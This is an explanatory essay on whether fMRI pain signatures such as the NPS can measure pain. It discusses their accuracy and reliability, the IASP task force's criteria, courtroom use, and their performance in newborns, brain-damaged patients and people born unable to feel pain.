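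Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed*, tested how much of the brain a model must include to predict pain intensity. They combined 11 studies of heat pain, with 376 participants in total, and used seven to build their models and four to check them. They divided the brain into 486 small regions and trained a separate model on each. They also trained models on larger networks, on combinations of regions linked to pain, and on the whole brain.

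Fifty-one of the 486 brain regions could each predict pain ratings on their own, and the best predictor varied with who was in the sample. Models that combined several brain systems predicted ratings about 20% more accurately than any single region or network. Adding data from the rest of the brain did not improve accuracy further.

Petre and colleagues applied six of the models to 18 further studies, with 15 people from each. Six studies involved painful heat, pressure or rectal stretching. The other twelve involved demanding mental tasks, unpleasant pictures or sounds, romantic rejection, or other people's pain. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best cut-off, which the researchers chose using the same data.

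| Brain areas in the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One small region in the cingulate cortex | 72% | 72% |
| One of 32 small networks | 77% | 76% |
| One of 7 large networks | 67% | 67% |
| Regions that receive signals of harm | 71% | 71% |
| Regions that NeuroSynth links to pain | 79% | 79% |
| Whole brain | 76% | 77% |

On average, the models that covered several brain systems distinguished pain better, as supporters of signatures would expect. But the model based on regions that receive signals of harm classified people no more accurately than the one based on a single small region.

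If 10% of people were in pain, only about 29% of those flagged by the most accurate of these models would be in pain. The NPS did better on the similar collection of studies used by Van Oudenhove and colleagues, and its results there would raise this figure to about 50%.

The twelve painless studies also left out the hardest comparison, a strong but harmless sensation in the body, such as the electric pulses or breathlessness. These models could be less specific in people having such sensations, just as the NPS turned out to respond to finger tapping after passing several tests with photographs.

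A high NPS score therefore doesn't establish pain, as the critics say, but fMRI can distinguish pain from other salient experiences. None of these studies tests whether a fixed signature can do so with a cut-off chosen in advance. To find out, researchers would have to scan the same people during several levels of pain and during equally intense touch, breathlessness and movement. They could then count how many of the scans taken without pain scored above the cut-off.

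### Predicting pain and producing it

Even a signature that passed this test might not measure the brain activity that produces pain. Mouraux and Iannetti compare such a signature to pupil size. Pupils widen when something hurts, often by an amount that matches the person's pain rating, but nobody thinks wide pupils cause pain. Similarly, a computer that recorded every cell carrying signals out of the eye could work out what someone was looking at, but this wouldn't mean those cells create the experience of seeing.

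A signature may rely on activity that comes before pain, such as the brain's first response to signals from burnt skin, or after it, such as preparing to pull away. Training can't separate this activity from the activity that produces pain, because the algorithm gives weight to anything that helps predict pain ratings.

Better evidence comes from checking whether pain changes when a region is stimulated or damaged. In four patients, researchers found 11 neurons in the anterior cingulate that responded to harmful stimuli, but electrical stimulation of the region caused no pain, even where they had found these neurons. Stimulating the insula has caused pain, but only rarely. Some studies suggest that damage to the insula reduces people's ability to feel pain, but a review of 24 people with strokes mainly affecting the insula on one side found no change in their pain thresholds. The undamaged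 side may have compensated. Mouraux and Iannetti conclude that the insula's role in producing pain is still an open question.

Petre and colleagues' results also suggest that their models miss some of what determines how much something hurts. If the whole-brain model measured the activity that produces pain, its score should account for nearly all the effect of a hotter stimulus on people's ratings. Petre and colleagues estimated that it accounted for only 12% of that effect, and 12% of the effect of expecting more pain. Noise in the scans makes these estimates too low. But the score also didn't change detectably when researchers changed people's pain ratings by showing them social cues or giving them a sense of control.

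A signature can be useful without measuring the cause of pain, as long as it rises and falls with pain and is unaffected by anything else that changes while it is in use. Pupil size might be a good guide to someone's pain in constant light, but it would be misleading if the light dimmed.

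## Why pain researchers reject brain scans as a test of pain

In the summer of 2005, a hose came loose at an asphalt plant in Tucson, Arizona, and sprayed a truck driver named Carl Koch with hot tar. According to the American Bar Association's *Personal injury lawyers turn to neuroscience to back claims of chronic pain* (2016), his burns healed, but more than a year later he still complained of pain in his right arm that kept him from working. He sued his employer, which accused him of faking the pain.

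Joy Hirsch, a neuroscientist who ran an fMRI centre at Columbia University, scanned Koch's brain. Scientific American's *Pain Cases May Usher Brain Scans into the Courtroom* calls his the only pain case involving brain imaging known to have gone to trial. The pain researcher Vollert writes in *Chronic Pain Shouldn't Be Judged With Brain Scans* that the judge let a neuroscientist testify that Koch's pain was visible on a scan, and that the case settled for more than ten times the employer's first offer.

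### The task force

In 2015, the IASP set up a task force to examine whether brain imaging could show that a particular person has chronic pain, usually defined as pain lasting more than three months. Davis, Flor and colleagues published the task force's conclusions in *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain* in September 2017. They mention that a US state court had accepted testimony based on fMRI as evidence of pain, citing articles about Koch's case. They date the ruling to 2015, although Koch sued in 2006, so they may have taken the date from news coverage such as Reardon's *Neuroscience in court* (2015). The court did not publish its judgment, so the ruling set no precedent.

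The ten members disagreed about what brain signatures measure. They included Tor Wager, who led the development of the NPS, and Gian Domenico Iannetti, who had argued that much of the brain activity linked to pain reflects salience. Two other members were legal scholars. One of them, Pustilnik, had argued in *Imaging Brains, Changing Minds* (2015) that pain imaging was reliable enough for courts to admit for some purposes.

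They nevertheless agreed that brain imaging is not reliable enough to support or contradict a person's claim to be in chronic pain. By that standard, Koch should not have been able to use his scan, nor his employer to use one against him. The task force still encouraged researchers to use scans to study pain. It also accepted that experts could explain to a court how chronic pain works in general, as long as the court heard that this proved nothing about the claimant.

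### The seven criteria

Davis and colleagues listed seven criteria for a brain measure of pain and said that researchers had not yet adequately met them. They didn't grade the NPS on each, but later research makes a rough grading possible.

Criterion 1 is a precise definition. Researchers must specify which voxels to use, how much activity to expect in each relative to the others, how to check data quality, and what cut-off to use. The NPS specifies the voxels well because its weights are fixed. The formula for the score also seems to matter little. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) compared the usual weighted sum with two formulas that ignore the overall size of the response, and found no significant difference in how well they worked. But the NPS has no standard cut-off, because the best one varies with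 the comparison and the scanner.

Criterion 2 is that researchers can apply the measure to an individual without already knowing how much pain that person is in. The NPS meets this criterion in a narrow sense, since researchers can calculate a score from one person's activity map. However, its best results come from forced-choice tests, which assume that one of the person's two scans was taken during more pain than the other.

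Criterion 3 requires validated procedures for the whole test, from the instructions the patient hears to the interpretation of the score. In 2017 researchers hadn't even agreed on how to process the scans. Han and colleagues combined eight studies that had used different procedures, and NPS scores rose with pain ratings in all of them, so some variation in procedure is evidently tolerable. But each study had different participants, so the result doesn't show that two hospitals would reach the same verdict about the same patient.

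Criterion 4 requires a check that the test has worked for the person in the scanner. The measure must give consistent results, and each session needs positive and negative controls. A positive control is brain activity unrelated to pain that must appear if the scan is valid. For example, the patient could watch a flashing pattern, and the test would count only if the visual cortex responded. A negative control is activity that must be absent, such as the pattern that finger tapping produces. The NPS has no standard controls of this kind.

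A brain-scan test of pain would also need safeguards against cheating. Davis and colleagues give the example of people deliberately hurting themselves during the scan. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), written for US judges, says people might be able to cheat by thinking about pain. People hypnotised to feel pain show activity in the "pain matrix", and nobody knows whether a vivid memory of a kidney stone looks different on a scan from current back pain. In the first NPS experiment, recalling pain produced much lower scores than feeling it. But those volunteers were recalling the heat only to rate it, whereas a claimant would have a strong motive to produce a high score and perhaps months to practise. People may also be able to learn to lower their scores. One experiment that Han and colleagues analysed gave volunteers feedback on their brain activity to help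 them suppress their NPS response.

Criterion 5 is diagnostic accuracy. Researchers must know the test's sensitivity and specificity, and how likely a person with a high score is to be in pain, which depends on how common pain is in the group. Researchers have such figures for the NPS in distinguishing painful heat from warmth in healthy volunteers, but these are of little use to a court deciding whether someone has chronic back pain. Davis and colleagues complain that lawyers had submitted scans as evidence when nobody had measured the method's sensitivity or specificity.

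Criterion 6 is support from other methods, such as experiments on animals or recordings from inside the human brain, and the NPS has some. Han and colleagues cite a study that used capsaicin to make people's skin more sensitive to pain. Healthy people showed the expected NPS response, but a person born unable to feel pain because of a genetic mutation did not. The older "pain matrix" does worse, because it responds to harmful stimuli even in such people. However, the NPS result comes from a single case, and the mutation affects the nerves that carry signals of harm to the brain, so the result shows that the score depends on those signals but not that it depends on pain.

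Criterion 7 requires the measure to work for the kind of patient being tested and under the conditions of the test. Researchers would need to allow for the scanner and software, and for whether the person had slept, eaten or drunk coffee. Blood vessel disease can also change the fMRI signal even when neural activity stays the same.

The NPS fails this criterion most clearly for the patients the task force had in mind. Researchers have tested it mainly on pain they can switch on and off, whereas chronic pain may stay constant throughout a scan and go undetected. Constant pain could also make the score misleading. If it already keeps blood flow high in the relevant regions, blood flow may not rise much further when a researcher adds painful heat, so a patient in severe pain could have a smaller response than a healthy person.

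### How repeatable the score is

Criterion 4 requires consistent results, which Han and colleagues tested by measuring the same people twice. They report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from error or changes over time. An ICC of 1 means that everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others. By convention, an ICC above 0.75 is excellent and one below 0.4 is poor.

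| Time between measurements | People | Painful trials per person | ICC of NPS score | ICC of pain ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 295 | About 70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| About 5 days | 29 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| About a month | 40 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The figures in the top row are averages from eight studies of heat pain in healthy people, in which researchers compared the earlier half of each person's trials with the later half. The bottom row comes from people with chronic back pain, who felt pressure on a thumbnail. The small number of trials (five) may explain their lower ICC better than the longer interval does, because the ICC was about as low in short-interval studies when Han and colleagues used equally few trials.

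Reaching excellent reliability took at least 60 trials on average. At 10 seconds each, that is 10 minutes of painful heat, not counting rests. In the same-day studies, people's own ratings were that reliable after a single trial.

The score was also much less repeatable when Han and colleagues tried to isolate the response to stronger pain by subtracting each person's response to the mildest heat from their response to hotter stimuli. The average ICC fell from 0.81 to 0.25 for the NPS, but only from 0.93 to 0.80 for the ratings.

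One reason is that subtraction combines the random errors in both measurements. Another is that the score may be repeatable partly for reasons unrelated to pain. Some people's brains may respond strongly to any touch or warmth in every scan, and subtracting the response to mild heat removes that consistent difference between people. A high ICC therefore shows that the NPS measures something stable about a person, but that could partly be the size of their response to any stimulus.

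### Why tracking one person is easier than ranking many

Han and colleagues also tested how well the NPS predicts pain ratings. They report effect sizes of 1.45 for changes within a person and 0.49 for differences between people. By convention, the first is very large and the second is medium, though they measure different things.

The 1.45 measures how consistently scores and ratings rose together from person to person, not how closely. If the correlations within each person are normally distributed, a value of 1.45 means that about 93% of people had a positive one. These correlations were small, with averages between 0.14 and 0.35 in the eight studies, because a single trial is very noisy. The correlation between people was about 0.20, which seems hardly any worse.

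But the researchers had already averaged dozens of trials per person before calculating the correlation between people. In the original NPS experiment, averages of only 12 trials gave a correlation of 0.74 for differences that were mostly within people. So the NPS is much better at tracking changes in one person's pain than at ranking people by how much pain they feel, although comparing the two effect sizes is a poor way to show it.

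Random error can't explain the weak correlation between people. Even if two measures follow exactly the same thing, errors in both limit how strongly they can correlate:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings) = √(0.84 × 0.92) ≈ 0.88

The actual figure of 0.20 is far below this limit, so people must differ in lasting ways that affect only their scores or only their ratings. Han and colleagues suggest that heart rate, breathing, head movement and the general size of the blood-oxygen signal can affect scores, and that a stoical person may give lower ratings than someone who readily expresses pain. Most of these differences cancel out when researchers compare results from the same person.

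Experiments also make it easier to predict changes within a person than differences between people. Researchers vary the temperature from trial to trial, which pushes both the score and the rating up and down. In most of these studies, everyone received the same temperatures, so temperature can't explain why one person says that something hurts more than another person does, which is the question a court would ask.

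Researchers can do better by training a model on differences between people. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, which Iannetti co-wrote, describes the largest attempt, with 1,046 people in six datasets. The researchers trained the model on 199 people who had all received laser pulses of the same energy. In the larger group they came from, people's average ratings of those pulses ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10.

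In 200 people left out of the training, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50. In the other tests, which included pressure, longer-lasting heat and people from three countries, the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. The highest came from only 16 patients with lasting pain after shingles. The NPS and SIIPS1 also predicted differences between people in some of the datasets, but not in others.

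A correlation of 0.50 is good for this kind of research but would be of little use in court. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, the model would correctly pick the more sensitive of two people about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.20, it would do so 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The model's predictions of people's ratings are also imprecise. They would typically be off by about 1.5 points out of 10, compared with about 1.7 for guessing the average rating for everyone.

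The model might improve with more data. When trained on 70 or fewer people, it did worse than guessing the average. Its performance became stable only when the whole sample, including the people held back for testing, exceeded 150. Adding questionnaires and tests of pain thresholds raised the share of variation it explained from 24% to 36%. But the model learned from ratings, so it may partly predict how readily people choose high numbers.

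Another approach is to build a separate model for each patient. *AI Decodes the "Brain Fingerprint" of Chronic Pain*, from Neuroscience News, describes research led by Choong-Wan Woo, who also led the development of SIIPS1. The research suggests that chronic pain takes a highly individual form in each patient's brain and that personalised models can track it. These models benefit from comparing people with themselves. But a personalised model would normally have to learn from the patient's ratings, so it would not help an insurer who doubted those ratings.

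### Overruling a person's report

Davis and colleagues start from the principle that "If a patient honestly reports pain, they have pain." This holds even when the patient's brain response is unusual or the pain has no known cause. A signature that contradicts an honest report must therefore be wrong, and a court should not use it to overrule that report, even if the signature met all seven criteria.

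This argument applies only to honest reports, but in a lawsuit the dispute is usually about whether the report is honest. If researchers had tested a signature on thousands of people with chronic pain who had no reason to lie, and it had almost never missed their pain, a low score would be some evidence that a claimant was lying. A court could accept that evidence and still hold that honest reports are true.

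Davis and colleagues say that using brain scans as legal evidence would be unethical until researchers have properly validated them. They say courts could then weigh a scan alongside the person's medical history and behaviour, just as they weigh DNA evidence, which is also never certain.

Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026), in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, maintain that self-report will always be the gold standard for measuring pain. Their co-authors include Rolf-Detlef Treede, who sat on the 2017 task force. In a separate article for the public, Vollert argues that a pain lie detector is impossible because pain causes stress, so any brain pattern for pain will also be a pattern for stress. Researchers develop these tests on curious, fairly relaxed volunteers, but the people who would have to take them may have faced years of disbelief and could lose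 their income if the scan fails to show their pain.

This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't prove that no test could ever distinguish pain from stress. Stress could produce false alarms, but it could also hide pain, since NPS scores tended to fall when healthy people looked at upsetting photographs. Researchers could study the effect of stress by making volunteers anxious in the scanner, though they could hardly reproduce the stress of a claimant whose livelihood is at stake. Vollert also writes that the IASP has called pain lie detectors useless, but the 2017 statement doesn't go that far.

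In *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*, Woo replies that researchers need not reject pain biomarkers as futile. He agrees with the critics that no biomarker can prove or disprove another person's pain, but thinks scans can add to what patients say without replacing it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the research is worth pursuing for purposes other than lie detection.

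The best argument for using scans in disputes is that the current system also makes many mistakes. Davis and colleagues cite a survey of cases in the US, Canada and the UK in which some people with strong evidence of chronic pain received nothing, while others whose claims may have been invented received compensation. The National Academies add that some successful claimants are faking and many more may be exaggerating. Vollert points out that women, people of colour and poor people are less likely to be believed. An accurate test would help these people most. On this view, an imperfect scan could be worth using if it made fewer mistakes than judges do now.

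However, using scans as evidence could create new problems. Davis and colleagues cite research suggesting that brain images can influence jurors too much, and they propose that courts consider limiting experts to spoken testimony. A voluntary test could also become compulsory in practice. Once some claimants submit scans, judges may expect one from everybody and suspect those who refuse. People who can't afford a scan would also be at a disadvantage.

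Scans could also harm people who have made no claim. Employers and insurers might turn away anyone whose scan suggested a high sensitivity to pain or a risk of chronic pain. Even a model that ranks people only slightly better than chance could be profitable, because an insurer cares about average costs and can tolerate many mistakes about individuals.

### When no report is possible

The ethical argument is different for infants, people with advanced dementia and others who can't describe their pain, because they give no report for a scan to overrule. Other ways of assessing their pain can also mislead doctors. Davis and colleagues think brain-based tests would be particularly valuable for these patients, and would also help where a patient's words and behaviour conflict.

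The main dangers are that a false alarm leads to unnecessary and possibly harmful painkillers, and that a missed case leaves someone in pain. How much a scan would help depends on how bad each mistake is. If leaving a patient in pain is nine times as bad as giving an unnecessary painkiller, doctors should treat anyone whose chance of being in pain is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of treating and not treating are equal (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9).

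Suppose the NPS were as accurate for these patients as it was at telling painful heat from warmth. If 72% of a group were in pain, about a third of the people the scan cleared would be in pain. Doctors should therefore treat even the people it cleared, so the scan would make no difference. If only 10% were in pain, about 2% of the people it cleared and 30% of those it flagged would be in pain. The scan would then be useful, because doctors could treat only the people it flagged.

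But nobody knows whether the NPS would be that accurate. Criterion 7 requires researchers to validate a test in the group they want to use it on. The case for using scans is strongest for people who can't report their pain, but scans are also hardest to validate in these people, because researchers have to compare scores with less direct evidence, such as behaviour or the response to painkillers.

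### Courts and doctors since 2017

The 2017 statement remains the main point of reference, and Vollert still cited it as the IASP's position in 2026. Official advice to US judges is no more favourable to pain scans. The National Academies' guide says "We do not know" whether brain imaging can detect pain. It describes the research as a few small studies, usually of college students who feel brief pain in a laboratory. The complaint about small samples is now out of date, since several studies have included hundreds of people. But most participants are still healthy volunteers, who differ a great deal from older people with back pain.

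According to the guide, the issue had not yet reached the courts. Moriarty (2026) likewise writes in *Off-Label Neuroimaging* that lawyers have offered fMRI in court only as a lie detector, and without success. Neither account fits Koch's case, which may have been overlooked, or left out because the court published no judgment and the parties settled.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony in US federal courts only if it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. A 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. The committee behind the amendment noted that many judges had wrongly left that decision to the jury.

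Moriarty proposes two further tests. For medical scans, courts should give more weight to the consensus among doctors. For other uses, such as lie detection, they should ask whether anyone has tested the method under real-world conditions. A federal appeals court considered this question in 2012 when it upheld a decision to exclude fMRI lie detection. A pain scan would currently fail both tests, because doctors use fMRI mainly to plan brain surgery and experiments on volunteers don't reproduce the conditions of a disputed claim.

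However, Moriarty reports that courts often admit diffusion tensor imaging, which maps the brain's wiring, as evidence of traumatic brain injury, even though doctors have not adopted it for diagnosis. The National Academies also note that the rules of evidence do not fully apply in some administrative proceedings, which may make it easier to introduce a pain scan there than in court.

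## Signatures in brains unlike the training sample

Researchers trained the NPS on 20 healthy adults, but many of the people who most need a pain test have brains that are immature, damaged or otherwise unusual. The IASP task force's seventh criterion requires separate proof that a test works in such people.

We can't detect a false alarm or a miss from the score alone. We need independent evidence of what the person feels, such as a report we have reason to trust.

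### People born unable to feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain because both copies of their SCN9A gene are faulty. Pain-sensing nerves use this gene to make Nav1.7, a sodium channel they need to fire properly. These people have a normal sense of touch, so they can feel and describe a pinprick without being hurt by it.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two pain-free people and four healthy people of similar age. Each received 24 one-second pinpricks on the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide, pressed with about the force of a 47-gram weight. On average, the pain-free pair rated the strength of the sensation at 4.6 out of 10, and the healthy group rated it at 4.4. The healthy group rated the pain at 3.2, while the pain-free pair felt none.

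The researchers compared activity in the "pain matrix", which they defined using 139 pain studies from the NeuroSynth database. They found no significant difference between the groups in the whole matrix or in the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate or secondary somatosensory cortex. Anyone who inferred pain from this activity would have concluded that the pinpricks hurt everyone.

But with two people in one group and four in the other, the study had little chance of finding a difference. To reach significance on a standard test, the group averages would have to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations, which is a huge effect. The researchers also analysed each person separately and found that many of these regions were clearly active in both pain-free people, which is more informative than the group comparison.

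In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Tor Wager objects that the researchers had not isolated the activity related to pain in the healthy group. A pinprick also causes a sensation of touch and attracts attention. Suppose touch and attention produce 8 units of activity in everyone, and pain adds 2 more in healthy people. The pain-free group would average 8 and the healthy group 10, and six people would probably be too few to reveal the difference. Wager would have measured how much activity rose in healthy people as a stimulus became more painful, then looked for the same rise in pain-free people.

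The experiment also could not test the NPS, because Salomons and colleagues measured the overall activity of regions and did not calculate a signature score.

McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, used capsaicin cream and heat to compare a man with SCN9A mutations to 12 healthy people. Han and colleagues cite this experiment in support of the NPS. The man reported no pain or unpleasantness, and his brain activity had essentially no overlap with the NPS. Yet blood flow rose in his primary somatosensory cortex and the upper part of his anterior cingulate. Inferring pain from the cingulate alone would have produced a false positive, which the NPS avoided.

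But the reported significance level (p < 0.001) is misleading. The test the researchers used can't produce a p-value below about 0.15 when it compares one person with 12, so they must have counted his six trials as six separate people.

This comparison was also an easier test than the one with pinpricks. McDermott and colleagues recorded from 38 of the thin nerve fibres called C-fibres in three patients, including this man, and none behaved like a pain fibre, whereas about 60% would in healthy people. The patients were also less sensitive than normal to warmth. Capsaicin and heat therefore sent a much weaker signal to his brain than to a healthy person's, whereas a pinprick would have sent a strong touch signal. A harder test would be to calculate the NPS score of a person who cannot feel pain during a strong pinprick.

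We can recognise the false alarms in these studies because the people could say that nothing hurt. Someone who has never felt pain might use the word differently from others, but these reports are not the only evidence. All three patients in the study by McDermott and colleagues had had painless injuries since childhood, including fractures, and the nerve recordings explain why.

### Pain after extensive brain damage

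The NPS is more likely to miss pain in Roger, the patient described in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. A brain infection at 28 destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala. The insula and anterior cingulate contain some of the most reliable positive weights in the NPS.

Roger was 55 at the time of the cold-water tests. A curtain hid his hand, and nobody told him whether the water would be cold or warm. He rated his pain or its unpleasantness at the maximum of 10 in three of the four cold trials and at 8.7 in the other. His ratings in warm water were at or near zero. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men.

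Roger's heart rate and facial expressions support his ratings. His heart rate rose in cold water but not in warm water. An expert who watched silent videos without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain on his face 36% of the time in cold water and never in warm water. Roger has severe amnesia, so the researchers had to repeat the rating instructions every 30 seconds, and the healthy men were on average much younger than he was. These problems make it harder to say whether he feels more pain than other people, but they don't explain the contrast between cold and warm water.

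Destroyed tissue can't respond to pain, so it adds nothing to a signature score. In the earlier example with three regions, the score was 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.90, above the cut-off of 1.40. If disease destroyed the first region and the others responded as before, the score would fall to 1.00, and the test would miss the pain even if the person still felt it just as much.

We don't know whether the NPS would miss Roger's pain. The researchers tried on several days to scan him while he was in pain, but the pain made him move so much that they could not use the images. His thalamus and most of his somatosensory cortex survived, and these regions might respond more strongly than usual. The researchers cite a study of two people with damage to the left insula, whose primary somatosensory cortex was unusually active when heat hurt them. Extra activity would raise the NPS score only in voxels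 with positive weights, and those weights come from people whose brains had not had decades to adapt to an injury.

A forced-choice test might still work for Roger, because his surviving regions could respond more to cold water than to warm. A test with a fixed cut-off designed for healthy people would probably miss his pain. His ratings, face, heart rate and withdrawal from the water would all reveal the error.

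### People who feel pain but react less to it

Carriers of a mutation called R221W have fewer pain fibres in their skin. The mutation affects nerve growth factor, a protein that helps these fibres develop. Carriers with one copy can tell painful heat from harmless heat as well as other people, but they react less to pain and report a weaker, slower urge to escape it.

Perini, Ceko and colleagues (2020), in *Mutation Carriers with Reduced C-Afferent Density Reveal Cortical Dynamics of Pain-Action Relationship*, scanned carriers during painful and harmless heat. Participants had to press a button during some stimuli and refrain during others, and carriers made more mistakes than the comparison group. They also had more activity in the brain areas for touch and movement, but not in the anterior insula or the middle of the anterior cingulate. Activity in those two regions became more closely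 coordinated as people felt a stronger urge to withdraw.

Tamasauskas, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *White matter differences in motor and affective-motivational networks of pain-indifferent carriers*, then compared the brain wiring of 11 carriers with that of 11 other people. They used diffusion MRI, which estimates the paths and density of nerve fibres from the movement of water. Carriers had less dense fibres in several pathways through the brainstem, mostly ones involved in movement. Their left anterior cingulate had fewer connections to the other eight regions in the analysis. Their right thalamus had a stronger connection than usual to the right anterior cingulate, but weaker connections to the left anterior cingulate and left insula.

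The researchers suggest that carriers underreact to pain because of differences in how the brain organises movement, not because they can't sense it. This is plausible, since they found no difference in the main pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. But the study was small, and its scans measured water movement in fewer directions than experts recommend for this analysis. The study also can't show whether the missing pain fibres caused the differences.

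Neither study calculated a signature score, so we don't know whether or how the NPS would be wrong in carriers. If their anterior insula and cingulate respond less than usual to pain, their scores might be lower than other people's. A lower score would understate the intensity of the heat if carriers feel it as strongly as anyone else, but it might accurately reflect how much the heat bothers them, since they have less urge to escape.

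Unlike Roger, carriers don't show how much pain they feel by how quickly they pull away, so someone watching them would probably underestimate it. The best check would be to ask them to rate intensity, unpleasantness and the urge to escape separately, and compare each rating with the score.

### Newborns

Newborns can't give any of these ratings, but they are the only group with very different brains in which researchers have tested both the NPS and SIIPS1. In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) scanned 37 healthy babies, up to 11 days old, and 10 adults while pricking their left feet. A change of scanner partway through split the babies into groups of 15 and 22.

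The researchers pricked the babies with two forces, equal to weights of about 6.5 and 13 grams. All the adults rated the stronger force as mildly painful, from 0.1 to 2.9 out of 10. The adults also received two harder pricks, which the researchers withheld from the babies to avoid distressing or injuring them.

The NPS assigns weights to positions in a standard adult brain, so before applying it, the researchers aligned the babies' scans with a template of a newborn brain, then warped that template to fit the adult one. They also allowed for the slightly different timing of the blood-oxygen signal in newborns. This procedure aligns a baby's insula with an adult's, but it can't ensure that the two have the same function.

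To compare each activity map with a signature, the researchers calculated their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = sum of (weight × activity) / [√(sum of weight²) × √(sum of activity²)]

The numerator is the ordinary signature score. Like a correlation, the result lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the overall size of the response, which makes it easier to compare babies with adults. But equal similarities don't show that the responses are equally strong, and they are even weaker evidence of equal pain.

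The average similarity to the NPS was between 0.008 and 0.018 in babies, and between 0.012 and 0.024 in adults who received the same pricks. These matches are weak because most of the activity in a map is unrelated to the signature. For the stronger prick, the match was statistically clear in the larger group of babies (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the smaller one (p = 0.048).

Babies' brain responses were similar to adults' overall, but there was an important difference in the regions with negative weights. Those regions, which become less active when adults are in pain, became more active when the researchers gave babies the stronger prick. The table marks this difference as "reversed".

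| Part of the signature | Adults | Newborns |
|---|---|---|
| NPS, all regions | Match | Match |
| NPS, positive weights | Match | Match, closer than in adults |
| NPS, negative weights | Weak match | Reversed |
| SIIPS1, all regions | Match | No match |
| SIIPS1, positive weights | Match | Match |
| SIIPS1, negative weights | Match | Reversed |

Duff and colleagues suggest that babies process the basic strength of a harmful stimulus much as adults do, but don't yet have the expectations, motives and understanding of context that SIIPS1 reflects. The positive NPS results fit this view, because the regions involved receive signals of harm fairly directly. The results also count against the old belief that such signals never reach a newborn's cortex.

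The SIIPS1 results are harder to interpret. Babies' brain activity did not match SIIPS1, perhaps because they lack expectations about pain or because immature connections between brain regions reversed the activity. The blood-oxygen signal might also be immature in those regions, although Duff and colleagues think this is less likely. Even in the 10 adults, SIIPS1 did not significantly track pain ratings (a correlation of 0.14), so the lack of a match in babies is weak evidence about what they feel.

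It is also unclear whether the babies' NPS response reflected pain. The researchers applied PINES and three other comparison signatures to the adults, and none responded to the pricks. They left these signatures out of the analysis of the babies, so we can't tell whether babies' brains would have distinguished pain from other experiences in the same way. The experiment also included no harmless touch for comparison. Movement might have contributed to the babies' response, because such pricks trigger withdrawal reflexes in babies, and finger tapping alone raises the NPS score in adults.

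Other evidence doesn't resolve the question. According to Duff and colleagues, the pricks produce reflexes and electrical brain activity similar to those caused by medical procedures that break the skin, but weaker. The pricks cause no visible distress, but behaviour is an unreliable guide to pain, because some babies get high pain scores during a nappy change.

The NPS result therefore doesn't show what newborns feel. A newborn might feel pain much as an adult does, feel a rawer pain without an adult's ability to put it in context, or process the signal without feeling anything. All three are compatible with activity in the regions that receive signals of harm. To find out which is right, researchers would need to know how brain activity relates to feelings in newborns, but the NPS is based only on how it relates to adults' reports. Duff and colleagues propose testing children aged six and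 over, who can rate their pain. That could show how the signatures change as the brain matures, but researchers would still have to extrapolate from six-year-olds to newborns.

### Patients who are awake but unresponsive

People with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, open their eyes but show no sign of awareness after a severe brain injury. Doctors define the condition as a complete absence of experience, which rules out pain. But they diagnose it from behaviour, and about 40% of these diagnoses are wrong.

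Markl, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, gave electric shocks to the left index fingers of 30 such patients and 15 healthy people. They alternated one minute of shocks, given every second, with one minute of rest. The healthy people rated the pain at 3.9 out of 10 on average.

The researchers looked for activity in regions they associated with the sensory side of pain, such as the somatosensory cortex, and in two they associated with its emotional side, the anterior insula and anterior cingulate. Fifteen patients (50%) had a response in at least one sensory region, and nine (30%) in at least one emotional region. Fourteen had no response in any region.

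Some of these responses are weak evidence of pain. In eight of the 15 patients with a sensory response, the cerebellum was the only active sensory region, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not part of the "pain matrix". If they accepted a 5% false-positive rate in each region, chance alone could produce five or six of the seven sensory responses outside the cerebellum, but only about three of the nine emotional responses, so at least some of the emotional responses are probably real. But the experiment compared shocks only with rest, so a harmless tap on the finger might have produced the same activity.

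A lack of activity is also inconclusive. Six of the 15 healthy people had no detectable response in either emotional region, although they all said the shocks hurt. These six included the two people who reported the most pain, 7 and 6 out of 10. On average, the six were 18 years older than the rest, which Markl and colleagues think may explain the result. Without their reports, anyone using the emotional regions to check for pain would have missed it in 40% of the healthy people.

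There is nothing to compare the patients' scans with. Patients who moved more in response to painful stimulation at the bedside had less brain activity, so the scans and the behaviour suggest opposite conclusions about who feels more pain. Researchers have no way to tell which is the better guide. Movement and feeling depend on different pathways, and an injury can damage one and spare the other.

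Researchers have also compared unresponsive patients with minimally conscious patients, who show small, inconsistent signs of awareness. In *Disorders of Consciousness*, Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016) review several PET studies. In one, painful shocks activated the midbrain, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex in all 15 unresponsive patients, but not the insula, anterior cingulate or secondary somatosensory cortex. The cortical activity seemed cut off from the regions that normally process it further. In another study, minimally conscious patients showed activity in most of the "pain matrix", much as healthy people did, and the connections between regions were better preserved than in unresponsive patients.

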